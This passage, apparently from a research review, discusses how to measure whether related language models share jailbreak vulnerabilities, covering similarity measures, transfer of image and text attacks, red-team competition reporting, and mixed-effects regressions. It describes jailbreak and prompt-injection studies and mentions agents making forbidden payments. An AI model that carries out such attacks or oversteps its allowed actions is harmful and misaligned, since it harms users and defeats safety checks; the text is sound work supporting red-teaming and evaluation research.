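Researchers also need to log every failure and its cause, because a refusal, a timeout and a prompt blocked by a filter are different evidence about the model. If participants choose which attempts a judge sees, the organisers should at least judge a random sample of the rest. Checking the agent's actions automatically can make this easier. Uchibeke counted payments directly from the agent's actions and compared the results with the verdicts of two AI judges. One judge missed 36% of the confirmed forbidden payments.

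Writing down the analysis plan in advance makes selective reporting easier to spot. Uchibeke filed a plan that included having people check about 300 results by hand, and the paper reports that they didn't finish in time. Without the plan, readers might not have known that this evidence was missing.

Researchers should publish the attempts as well as the success rates. For the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They gave the full data to British and American government institutes, and gave developers the data on their own models. There is a good safety reason not to publish working attacks, but the public sample can't be used to study transfer to closed models, because the organisers selected attacks that didn't transfer. Outsiders should also be able to check the ranking, because Anthropic proposed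 the competition and its models were ranked the most robust, even though Gray Swan ran it and hid the models' names.

A public table could let readers work out which participants attacked which models, in what order, and how much of the ranking depends on a few people, without revealing the attacks. It could replace each attack and participant with a code and list the model, scenario, time and outcome of every attempt. It should also group near-identical attacks.

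## Whether similar models break on the same attacks

The competition and replay data suggest that related models share some weaknesses, but strong attacks or weak models could explain much of the overlap equally well. A better test needs a measure of model similarity that doesn't come from jailbreak results. Researchers can then check whether similar models break on the same attacks more often than attack strength predicts. Several such measures now exist, but few researchers have controlled for attack strength when comparing models.

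### Measures of likeness

Researchers use at least five measures of likeness, with very different requirements:

| Measure | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Family label | Developer, base model or training recipe | Public documentation |
| Token-choice distance | How the models continue the same fragments of text | Many short responses |
| Overlap of internal neighbourhoods | Which harmless prompts lie close together inside each model | Access to the models' internals |
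| Distance between response embeddings | The content of full responses to the same prompts | Full responses and a separate model to encode them |
| Agreement on errors | Wrong answers to the same test questions | Questions with known answers |

A family label takes almost no effort to assign, but it is crude. It can count a lightly retrained copy of a model and a much older model from the same developer as equally close relatives of that model. Developers of closed models also often don't disclose what they built on.

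Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a finer measure from population genetics. They gave models the same fragments of text and recorded the next token. Let P₁(a|g) be the share of responses in which one model continues fragment g with token a, and P₂(a|g) the same share for another model. Their similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum covers all fragments and tokens. S is 1 if the models always choose with the same probabilities and 0 if they never make the same choice. The distance between them is −log S. Because different models may split the same word into different tokens, Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters of each continuation when necessary.

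The measure needs several responses to each fragment. Suppose two identical models complete many fragments, each with two equally likely continuations. With one response per fragment, they would agree only half the time, so S would be about 0.5. With 32 responses, it would be about 0.97. Yax and colleagues used 128 fragments and 32 responses to each, or 4,096 short queries per model. They applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models and recovered many known family relationships. They checked the distances against model histories and benchmark scores, but not against jailbreaks.

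Angell and colleagues looked inside the models instead. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations, and counted each of these as a link. Their similarity score is

links present in both models / links present in at least one.

If two models share, on average, 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Neighbours chosen at random would give about 0.005. Calculating the score requires access to the models' internals.

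Researchers can compare closed models' full responses using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) average each model's embedded responses to a prompt and measure the distance between two models' averages. They square these distances, average them over all prompts and take the square root.

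Researchers could also calculate similarity from jailbreak results, for instance by correlating attack success rates on two models, attack by attack. The resulting score can describe a shared vulnerability, but using it to explain one would be circular, because it is calculated from the same results. The score can still be useful for prediction if researchers calculate it on some attacks and test it on others.

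### Some requests are harder for every model

Even unrelated models will look alike if the same requests are difficult on each of them. In experiments from 2024, researchers retried harmful requests with random variations and ranked the requests by how many attempts each took to succeed. The rankings typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 between models, except for one model with an unusual type of safeguard, where the correlations were 0.3 to 0.5. Chang and colleagues see a similar pattern in models they retrained, where the order of prompts from hard to easy is much the same across models but the overall difficulty differs.

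A correlation of 0.7 between two models from the same developer is unremarkable if models from different developers typically reach 0.7 too. The 2024 rankings cover requests rather than attacks, but attacks that work on nearly every model create the same problem.

### Image attacks that hardly transferred

Attacks that work on only one model avoid this problem. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, built image attacks on open models that accept both text and images, using more than 40 such models in all. The attacks always broke the models they were built on but had little or no effect on others, even when two models shared a language model or vision component.

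Attack images partly transferred between models that had started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data. An AI judge's score for harmful and helpful responses rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on these models, compared with 87.5% on the model used to build the images. Further training weakened the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack.

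Using several close relatives as sources worked much better. Images built on eight of them at once were almost as effective on a new relative as on the sources. The exception was a model that had an additional training stage. No image worked on it, although it had started from the same parameters.

Similarity between the models clearly mattered, because image attacks built in the same way failed on nearly all less similar models. The strength of the attacks therefore can't explain this pattern. But Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", and judged it from how the models were trained. Text attacks transfer much more readily than these image attacks did, so a text attack that works on two models is weaker evidence that they are closely related.

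### Internal likeness and text attacks

Angell and colleagues used a numerical measure of model similarity to study text attacks on 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The attack prompts combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests, and each model responded to every prompt ten times.

They defined an attack's strength on the source model as the average of the judge's ten scores, each between 0 and 1. An attack counted as successful on the target if at least one of the target's responses scored 0.5 or higher. They then measured how well strength on the source predicted success on the target using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

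As mentioned earlier, very similar models always had high scores, but so did some dissimilar ones. The relationship between similarity and score was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues suggest that the relationship strengthens with size, but six models are too few to establish that.

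AUROC doesn't correct for some attacks being stronger than others against every model. Suppose half of all attacks have a 70% chance of breaking any model on each try, the other half have a 10% chance, and two models have nothing else in common. If we know each attack's strength exactly and use it to predict which attacks will break the target within ten tries, the AUROC is about 0.80. This could explain why some dissimilar pairs had high scores. It doesn't explain why similar pairs never had low ones, since strong attacks should raise the scores of both kinds of pair.

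The relationship might arise because some of the models belong to the same family. In 57 of the 190 possible pairs, both models come from the same family, and such models may share both internal representations and safety training. If safety training determines which attacks work, similar representations would predict transfer without causing it. Angell and colleagues also measured representations 80% of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. This choice makes sense, but it probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

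### Making two models more alike

The best evidence from Angell and colleagues is an experiment that directly changed how similar two models were. They trained a student model from one family to imitate a teacher from another, using the teacher's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safeguards, but none of the teacher's responses to such requests.

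They did this with three pairs of models. In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The scores for the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. As a check, they also trained one Llama model on another, which hardly changed the score, perhaps because the two already had much in common.

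After the training, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, whether they came from the fixed collection or were newly built on the student. The teacher hadn't changed, and the student hadn't learned the teacher's safety behaviour directly. This result is therefore much better evidence that similarity itself affects transfer than the comparison between existing models is.

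One alternative explanation remains, because the experiment counts only attacks that exceed a certain strength on the student. If training on refusals made the student harder to break, fewer attacks would qualify, and those that did would be stronger on average, so they would work better on every model, including the teacher. Testing the same attacks on an unrelated third model would help settle this, because greater similarity between student and teacher should improve transfer to the teacher more than to the third model.

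The timing also doesn't quite fit the theory, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one depth, while transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but three pairs, each trained once with a single set of settings, can't show how much similarity a given amount of transfer requires.

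### Pairs of models are not independent

Comparing every model with every other produces many data points from few models. Angell and colleagues plot 380 pairs from 20 models, but their measures of similarity and transfer are the same in both directions, so only 190 pairs are distinct. Each model appears in 19 of these, so one unusual model shifts 19 points.

Suppose similarity and attack transfer are unrelated among 19 of 20 models. The twentieth gives erratic answers, so its 19 pairs fall two standard deviations below the others on both measures. Across all 190 pairs, this produces a correlation of about 0.26. A standard test that treats the pairs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0002, even though the correlation comes entirely from one model.

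The Mantel test, which dates from 1967, deals with this by shuffling models instead of pairs. A researcher puts each pair's similarity in one square table and its attack transfer in another, with the models in the same order, and correlates the matching entries. The researcher then shuffles the models in one table, moving each model's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a correlation at least as high as the original.

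In the example, one shuffle in 20 puts the odd model back in its own place and restores most of the correlation. The p-value is therefore a few per cent, far more reasonable than 0.0002.

The Mantel test assumes that, without a real association, any model could have had any other model's row, but model families violate this assumption. If models in each family have similar representations and also share safety training, nearly every shuffle will mix up the families and lower the correlation, so the p-value will be tiny even if the safety training is the only cause of shared breaks. Shuffling names only within families is a stricter test, but it ignores any evidence from comparisons between families. Neither version removes the attack effect, and a correlation between two tables of distances doesn't mean the same thing as an ordinary correlation between two traits.

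Angell and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test. For any two models, a researcher could take each attack's success rates and subtract that attack's average on models from other families. If the remainders are correlated across attacks, the two models have a shared vulnerability in the strict sense, and the researcher could then check whether internal similarity predicts its size. A mixed-effects regression can do both steps at once by treating similarity as a covariance between models.

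### Predicting how weak a new model is

Helm and colleagues studied far more models, but their aim was to predict a new model's overall attack success rate from its responses to only a few prompts. They sent 2,622 prompts, each the last message of a longer attack conversation, to 82 models from 24 providers. After leaving out three models with incomplete responses, they split the rest at random 200 times, each time using 50 models with known success rates to predict the rates of the other 29.

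The study compared several ways to predict how often attacks will succeed against a new model. A provider average assumes that the new model will be as weak as its developer's other models. A direct estimate is the share of successful attacks among the few prompts tried on the new model. A Rasch model gives every attack a difficulty and every model an overall robustness, so it accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The similarity-based method predicts the success rate from the models whose responses are most similar to the new model's.

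Combining likeness with the direct estimate beat the provider average with as few as five prompts. The provider average is a fairly weak baseline, because for a developer with only one model in the data it is just the average of all models. The Rasch model is a better comparison, and on its own it beat likeness alone with ten or more prompts. With five prompts and a keyword judge, it was off by 12.5 percentage points on average, and adding likeness and the direct estimate cut the error to 10.8.

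Model similarity helped most when there was little direct evidence. Adding it to the direct estimate reduced the average error by 5.2 points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. The method is therefore useful for deciding which of the models that hardly anyone has tested need attention first.

The prediction concerns the model-level effect, though, not the vulnerability profile. Helm and colleagues suggest that their measure captures "a general behavioral posture rather than category-specific vulnerability".

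The measure is also partly circular. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so two models that refuse most attacks will give similar responses. One cluster contained only three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Inflection and one from Z.ai. They came from different developers but shared a very low attack success rate and a distinctive way of refusing.

To check this, Helm and colleagues calculated similarity from non-harmful prompts alone. It predicted success rates about as well as similarity calculated from a typical category of harmful prompts, so the relationship is probably not purely circular. But some models also refuse non-harmful prompts, so responses to these prompts may partly reflect how readily a model refuses. In a later test, 23 of the models complied with an average of 73% of 100 non-harmful prompts, according to the keyword judge.

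Helm and colleagues report a Mantel correlation of 0.649 between two tables of distances among 11 categories of harmful request. The distances in the first table are based on the wording of each category's prompts, and those in the second on how differently each pair of categories arranges the models by likeness. The correlation means that categories with similar wording tend to arrange the models in similar ways, but it doesn't show that similar models break on the same attacks.

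Their experiment with defences is closer to a practical test of similarity. The defence was an example of a refused request, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers chose the most effective of 220 examples, then tried it on other models. A defence chosen for the most similar model reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for another model from the same provider. With an AI judge, the gap was much smaller, with reductions of 22.1 and 21.2 points.

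Defences, like attacks, differ in general strength. On the 15 models that received every defence, choosing defences by model similarity reduced the attack success rate by 27.6 points, as measured by the keyword judge. Giving all 15 the single best defence would have reduced it by 28.2 points. Nobody could have known in advance which defence was best, so choosing by similarity still has practical value. But the result gives little reason to think that similar models need the same specific defence.

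### Agreement on ordinary errors

The largest comparisons of models use wrong answers to test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses regressions to estimate how much each feature shared by two models adds to their agreement, measured as how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement averaged 42% on a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. On a Stanford leaderboard, it averaged 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong answers.

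The table gives the estimated change in agreement, in percentage points, with the other listed features held constant:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face, 349 models | Stanford, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not included |
| Difference in size greater by one standard deviation | −2.2 | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

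Among the Hugging Face models, many of which were adapted from the same base models, a shared architecture matters more than high accuracy. On the Stanford leaderboard, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a shared developer had no statistically clear effect.

Accurate models may agree because of the particular questions they get wrong. They miss only the hardest ones, and some of those may have one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Two accurate models would then make the same error even if they had nothing else in common. This is equivalent to the attack effect, and the regressions don't adjust for which questions each pair got wrong.

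The regressions also treat each pair of models as an observation, so 349 models become 60,726 observations. The standard error for a shared architecture is only about 0.1 percentage points, which is probably far too small. An effect of 7.6 points would very likely hold up after a correction, but the 2.2-point effect for a shared developer on the Stanford leaderboard is less certain.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found almost no sign that models of the same family make more similar errors. The study asked 15 open-weight models to estimate 529 quantities and measured how many powers of ten each answer was off by. Each model answered every question about 350 times, so random variation between answers hardly affected its average error on each question. These averages correlated at 0.833 between models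 of the same family and 0.825 between those of different families, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.36).

Pairs of models from the same generation were more alike (correlation 0.871) than other pairs (0.824, p = 0.02). This result is tentative because it was one of many exploratory comparisons and, judging from the list of models, probably only about six of the 105 pairs belong to the same generation, nearly all of them Qwen models.

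The high correlations between unrelated models show why the effect shared by all models has to be removed first. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Removing this trend lowered the average correlation between models from 0.83 to 0.69. The trend is only one of the things that make a question hard for every model.

A difference that looks trivial in the raw correlations could reflect a substantial similarity once researchers remove what all models share. As a rough calculation, if we treat the correlation of 0.824 between models of different generations as the part common to all models, only 0.176 remains for anything more specific. The extra 0.047 for models of the same generation is about a quarter of that remainder, while the extra 0.008 for models of the same family is only about 5%.

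Models that make similar ordinary errors may not be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, because a wrong answer usually reflects missing knowledge or poor reasoning, while a successful jailbreak gets past safety training that developers design separately. Two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry and still refuse different requests.

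## Mixed-effects models for red-team results

Two models may fail against the same attacks because the attacks are strong, because both models are weak, or because they share a vulnerability. A mixed-effects regression can estimate how much each of these contributes, even if some cells of the results table are empty. It combines fixed effects, which it estimates separately for each item, with random effects, which it treats as draws from a distribution.

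### The terms of the regression

Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the regression works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A value of 0 means a 50% chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, researchers can add up any number of effects without predicting a success rate above 100%. For red-team results, the sum is

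log-odds of success = overall level + model effect + attack effect + study effect + judge effect + attack-by-family effect + attack-by-model effect.

The table shows what each term absorbs, with invented values for one attack on one model:

| Term | What it absorbs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level | The success of an average attack on an average model | −1.5 |
| Model effect | How easily this model breaks over all attacks | +0.5 |
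| Attack effect | How well this attack works over all models | +1.2 |
| Study effect | The requests, attempt limits and other settings of one study | +0.1 |
| Judge effect | How lenient the judge is in general | +0.3 |
| Attack-by-family effect | How much better this attack works on this model family than the terms above predict | +0.8 |
| Attack-by-model effect | Anything peculiar to this attack on this model | −0.2 |

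The values add up to +1.2, which is a 77% chance of success. Without the attack-by-family effect, the sum would be +0.4, or 60%.

In lme4, a free package for the statistical language R, the formula is:

```
glmer(cbind(successes, failures) ~ judge +
      (1 | model) + (1 | attack) + (1 | study) +
      (1 | attack:fam) + (1 | attack:model),
      family = binomial)
```

Each row of the data holds the successes and failures of one attack on one model in one study, as scored by one judge. The term `(1 | attack)` gives each attack its own random effect, and a colon between two labels gives each combination of them its own effect. The model family column is named `fam` because R already uses `family` for the type of outcome.

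The judge term assumes that a lenient judge multiplies the odds of success by the same factor everywhere, which was not true of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues compared. If the table includes several judges, the regression therefore also needs `(1 | attack:judge)`, and preferably a judge-by-model term.

### Average weakness and shared vulnerability

Researchers can add a family intercept, written `(1 | fam)`, to measure whether a family's models are weaker or stronger on average than other models. This intercept shifts the log-odds of every attack by the same amount, so it can't capture a shared vulnerability to particular attacks. That requires a term that varies by both attack and family.

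In the earlier example, Models P, Q and R were equally robust overall, so a regression would show no difference between the family intercepts. But if an attack had a 70% chance of breaking P and Q, which belong to the same family, and a 10% chance of breaking R, its attack-by-family effect would be about +1.5 for P and Q's family and −1.5 for R's.

The variances of the random effects show how similar the models' vulnerability profiles are. Suppose the regression estimates a variance of 2.0 for attack effects, 0.6 for attack-by-family effects and 0.4 for attack-by-model effects. Across attacks, the true log-odds of breaking any one model have a variance of 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0. Two models from different families share only the attack effects, so their true log-odds have a correlation of 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. Two models from the same family also share the attack-by-family effects, so their correlation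 is 2.6/3.0, or 0.87. The model effects and family intercepts don't affect these correlations because they are the same for every attack.

The correlation of 0.67 between unrelated models comes entirely from some attacks being stronger than others. If we subtract the attack effects, the correlation is 0 between families and 0.6/1.0 = 0.60 within a family, where it measures shared vulnerability in the strict sense.

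Researchers observe successes and failures, though, and this likeness is very hard to see when each attack runs only once. Suppose 100 attacks each run once on every model, and each model breaks on half of them. With the variances above, two models from different families would both break on about 30 attacks, and two from the same family on about 32. Chance typically moves such a count by four or five. If each attack ran enough times to measure its success rate on each model accurately, 100 attacks would usually be enough to tell a correlation of 0.87 from one of 0.67.

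The same variances determine how much a result on one model should change the prediction for another. Suppose an attack of average strength has an expected success rate of 20% on two related models. Researchers run it many times on the first model and find that the log-odds of success are 2 units higher than expected. The best estimate for the second model then rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units, from 20% to about 45%. The estimate for a model from another family would stay at 20%.

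Even for the related model, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 15% to 80%. An auditor could reasonably use this prediction to decide which attack to try first, but it's too uncertain to replace the test.

### Using degrees of similarity

A family label marks any two models as either related or unrelated. A similarity matrix, usually called K, instead gives each pair of models a number, for example on a scale from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones. Researchers can build it from any measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the jailbreak results.

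For each attack, the regression then has one effect per model, and K determines how closely those effects move together. If σ²(K) is the variance of these effects, the covariance between the effects on models m and n is

σ²(K) × K(m, n).

The correlation between the two models' true log-odds across attacks becomes

[σ²(attack) + σ²(K) × K(m, n)] / [σ²(attack) + σ²(K) + σ²(attack-by-model)].

With the variances from the example, two models with a similarity of 0.5 would have a correlation of 2.3/3.0, or 0.77. If K is 1 within families and 0 between them, the formula gives 0.87 and 0.67 again, so the attack-by-family term is a special case of this one.

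Researchers can also apply K to the model effects, so that similar models have similar average weakness. On its own, this has the same limitation as a family intercept. Only the version with a separate set of effects for each attack captures shared vulnerability.

The standard lme4 formula does not accept the similarity matrix K, but the R package brms does. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) used brms for red-team data, though without a similarity matrix.

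A table of similarities can serve as K only if it is a valid covariance matrix. For example, if Model A has a similarity of 0.9 to Model B, and B has a similarity of 0.9 to Model C, then the similarity between A and C must be at least 0.62. Scores calculated pair by pair may not meet this requirement, so researchers need to check the matrix and adjust it if necessary.

If every pair of models has a similarity of at least 0.8 in K, most of the K term is the same for all pairs, and the regression can't distinguish that part from the attack effect. It can still show that similar pairs fail on the same attacks more than dissimilar pairs do. But how much of the overlap is attributed to shared vulnerability rather than attack strength depends on where researchers set the zero point of K, meaning which pairs they treat as unrelated.

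### Galton's problem

Researchers in other fields recognized the problem of related observations long before AI researchers did. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) traces it to 1889, when Francis Galton objected to treating societies as independent cases if they had inherited or borrowed customs from one another. In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that species pose the same problem. Because species descend from common ancestors, a test that treats them as independent exaggerates the significance of its results.

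Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, gives an example from linguistics. Worldwide, languages with more speakers seem to have more distinct sounds, but within any one large region the trend is weak, and in some regions it reverses. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania and the Americas, so much of the apparent correlation comes from differences between continents. A correlation between the size of AI models and their robustness could arise in the same way if one developer made the largest models and also had the best safety training.

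Linguists mostly responded by choosing languages that were as unrelated as possible. One well-known sample from the 1980s had 50 languages, with no more than one from each language family or cultural area. Macklin-Cordes and Round object that this approach discards most of the data and that the remaining languages still aren't independent. Biologists first tried similar sampling, but later changed their statistics to allow for relatedness, which let them keep all the species.

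The case for the biologists' solution is even stronger in red teaming, because researchers there want to estimate the effect of relatedness, which linguists often want to remove. Keeping only one model per family would avoid counting relatives as independent evidence, but it would also discard every comparison that could show whether relatives share vulnerabilities.

Family trees also leave out similarities that don't come from descent. Languages borrow words from their neighbours, and species in similar environments can evolve similar traits. Similarly, AI developers may train a model on another company's outputs or patch their models against the same public attacks. A matrix based on the models' responses could capture some of these similarities.

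Attacks can also be related. For example, the 103 fake confirmation messages in Uchibeke's study came from only eight user sessions. Adding `(1 | session)` and `(1 | session:fam)` would let attacks from the same session share a strength and an effect on each family. If different people used the same technique, the technique would need its own pair of terms.

### Estimates for rarely tested models

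An AI model with only a few results can easily have an extreme success rate by chance. Random effects reduce this problem through partial pooling, which moves each model's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the model has less data.

Suppose an average model breaks on 30% of attempts, and model effects have a variance of 1.0. If attacks of average strength break another model on six of ten attempts, the regression estimates the attack success rate for that model at about 51%. If they break it on 600 of 1,000, the estimate is about 60%. The observed rate is 60% in both cases, but ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck.

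With a family intercept, the estimate moves towards the family's average instead. That usually improves predictions, but it can be dangerous for safety decisions. If a developer's earlier models were robust and a new one is weak, the estimate will make the new one look safer than its few results suggest. Researchers should therefore publish the raw counts and the uncertainty next to the pooled estimate.

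*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute that uses partial pooling for AI evaluations. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The paper's regression puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, with wide uncertainty. Red-team results have the same imbalance when most attempts use one kind of attack.

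Luettgau and colleagues use Bayesian regressions, which need a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. In an example that compares two models, the prior puts about 95% of its weight on standard deviations below 0.2 for the differences between models. This prior probably has limited influence on their results because they have thousands of answers, but with sparse data it could determine the result. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the estimate for the model that broke on six of ten attempts would be about 31%, almost the same as the overall average.

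Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating a prior openly lets other researchers criticize it. That is a fair defence, but openness only helps if someone repeats the analysis with other reasonable priors. For rarely tested models, those results should appear alongside the main ones.

### Fixed or random effects

Researchers have to decide whether to treat AI models as fixed or random effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats them as fixed, because researchers usually choose particular models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. This makes sense for a study that compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random effects are more useful when some models have few results, or when the aim is to predict how a new model will perform.

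Researchers can study shared vulnerability even if they treat models as fixed. Messing treats test questions as random, so the question-by-model effects are random too, even though the models are fixed. Similarly, a red-team researcher could give each model a fixed effect and still estimate the variance of the attack-by-family effects. The researcher wouldn't need family intercepts, because the model effects would already contain them.

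Choosing between fixed and random effects is harder for attacks. With fixed attack effects, the regression compares models only on attacks that several of them faced. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) uses this approach to study whether people reuse prompt injections that others have sent them. It compares people who received the same text but had different outcomes. Texts with only one observation drop out, but the most demanding version of the analysis still includes 80,802 received attacks, based on 11,607 texts.

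Few red-team tables are that large, so losing every attack tried on only one model could be a serious loss. In a logistic regression with fixed effects, attacks that always succeed or always fail also contribute nothing to comparisons between models. Random effects keep all of these results but require the stronger assumption that, apart from what the recorded results reveal, an attack's strength is unrelated to which models researchers chose to test. Follow-up testing can violate this assumption when failures go unpublished.

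### What the data cannot separate

Some questions have no answer in a given dataset, however good the software is. The table lists common cases:

| Gap in the data | Effects that researchers can't separate | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| One model per family | Attack-by-family and attack-by-model | A second model from several of the families |
| One family per developer | Base model and the developer's safety policy | Models from different developers with the same base |
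| One study per model | Model and study | A model that both studies tested |
| One run per attack and model | Attack-by-model and chance | Repeated runs |

In the worked example, a study with one model per family could estimate only the sum of the attack-by-family and attack-by-model variances, which is 1.0. It could not determine whether the family contributed 0.6 of that, all of it, or none.

Family and developer policy are especially hard to separate for closed models. Two GPT models may break on the same attack because they share a base, because OpenAI trained them to follow the same rules, or because the same filter screens their inputs. Open-weight models provide better comparisons because different groups retrain the same base. If Llama 2 shares a vulnerability with Vicuna, which a group outside Meta trained, Meta's safety policy can't be the whole explanation, although Vicuna may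 have inherited some of Meta's safety training from the base.

Adding more predictors doesn't solve this problem if they all change together. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) studies how different kinds of images affect jailbreaks. Its main regressions have condition numbers of 28 and 22, where a high number means some predictors nearly duplicate others. Replacing the image categories with measured features raised the number to more than 450, because every image in a category had the same values. A red-team regression would have the same trouble if it included the base model, developer and safety policy as separate predictors and all three were constant within each family.

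In one condition of the same study, no attack on Claude succeeded. The log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, so the estimated difference between conditions was very large, and the researchers treat it as descriptive only. A prior or a random effect would keep the estimate finite, but its size would depend heavily on that choice.

Having too few models or families is a less obvious limitation, because the software will usually still print an estimate. With four families, the 95% interval for the variance of the family intercepts runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate, even if researchers know each family's average exactly. With 20 families, it runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) advises researchers with few clusters (groups of related observations) to report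 how many they have and to use bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses in place of the usual cluster-robust standard errors.

The attack-by-family variance is easier to estimate because four families and 100 attacks give 400 combinations. But all 400 come from the same four families. If one family has a serious common weakness and the other three have none, the regression will produce a moderate average that describes none of them. Even a precise estimate for these four families is therefore poor evidence about a fifth family.

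### Published uses in AI evaluation

No published red-team study appears to have fitted the full regression, but Van Doren and Ford (2025) come fairly close in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text-only and half with images, and ran each one on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Seventeen annotators then gave the 2,904 responses a total of 47,408 ratings. Their regression has fixed effects for the model and the type of prompt, and random intercepts for prompts and annotators.

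Prompts varied much more than annotators did (variance of 3.67 versus 0.43). A prompt one standard deviation above average has almost seven times the odds of success of an average prompt. This is good evidence that researchers need to account for attack strength when comparing models.

Van Doren and Ford also found that the most effective type of prompt depended on the model. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance of a harmful response was 19% for text-only prompts and 2% for prompts with images. For Qwen VL Plus, it was 21% for text and 43% for images. This is an attack-by-model effect for two broad types of attack. But the regression has no random effect for each prompt on each model, so within each type it assumes that the same prompts are strong against all four models. The study also has only one model per developer, so it can't be used to estimate how similar models in the same family are.

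Leaving out the prompt-by-model effect also makes the comparison between models look too precise. Each response received about 16 ratings, but each prompt ran only once on each model. The regression treats ratings of the same response almost as if they were separate tests of the model. For prompts with images, the regression estimates that GPT-4o is weaker than Claude by 0.28 log-odds (standard error 0.08). If the prompt-by-model effects had a variance of 3.0, the standard error would be roughly 0.15, and this difference would no longer be clear. The much larger gap between Claude and Pixtral would still be clear.

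*Same Model, Different Weakness* goes further by letting each model's effect depend on both language and prompt type. It has random intercepts for 363 prompts and 18 raters, but again none for each prompt-model pair. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* also has one intercept per prompt. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models use content planted by an attacker, has one random intercept per search topic, shared by all models. These choices may suit the studies' research questions, but none of the regressions can measure whether two models have similar vulnerability profiles.

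Messing's work on ordinary benchmarks does include the missing kind of term. It attributes 72.2% of the uncertainty in an average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to differences between questions within a subject, and 10.5% to questions being harder for some models than for others. The second figure understates how much individual models differ, because averaging over several models has reduced it. With four models, for example, the question-by-model variance would be more than half the question variance.

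*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured how earlier answers in a conversation shift a model's later yes-or-no judgments, using 12 models from five providers. It found the shift in models from every provider, but made no claim about differences between providers because the study included only one to four models from each. The same caution would be appropriate in most red-team papers.

The table brings together the published variance estimates. The three scales differ, so readers can compare numbers within a row but not between rows.

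| Study | Scale | Attacks, prompts or questions | Models | Item-by-model | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Doren and Ford, harmful responses | Variance of log-odds | 3.67 | fixed | not included | 0.43 |
| *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, two experiments | Variance of log-odds | 0.58 and 0.41 | fixed | not included | not included |
| Messing, MMLU | Share of the uncertainty in the average score | 72.2% | 6.7% | 10.5% | no judge needed |
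| Temkit, shifts in judgment | Share of total variance | 6.6% | 2.6% | not included | no judge needed |

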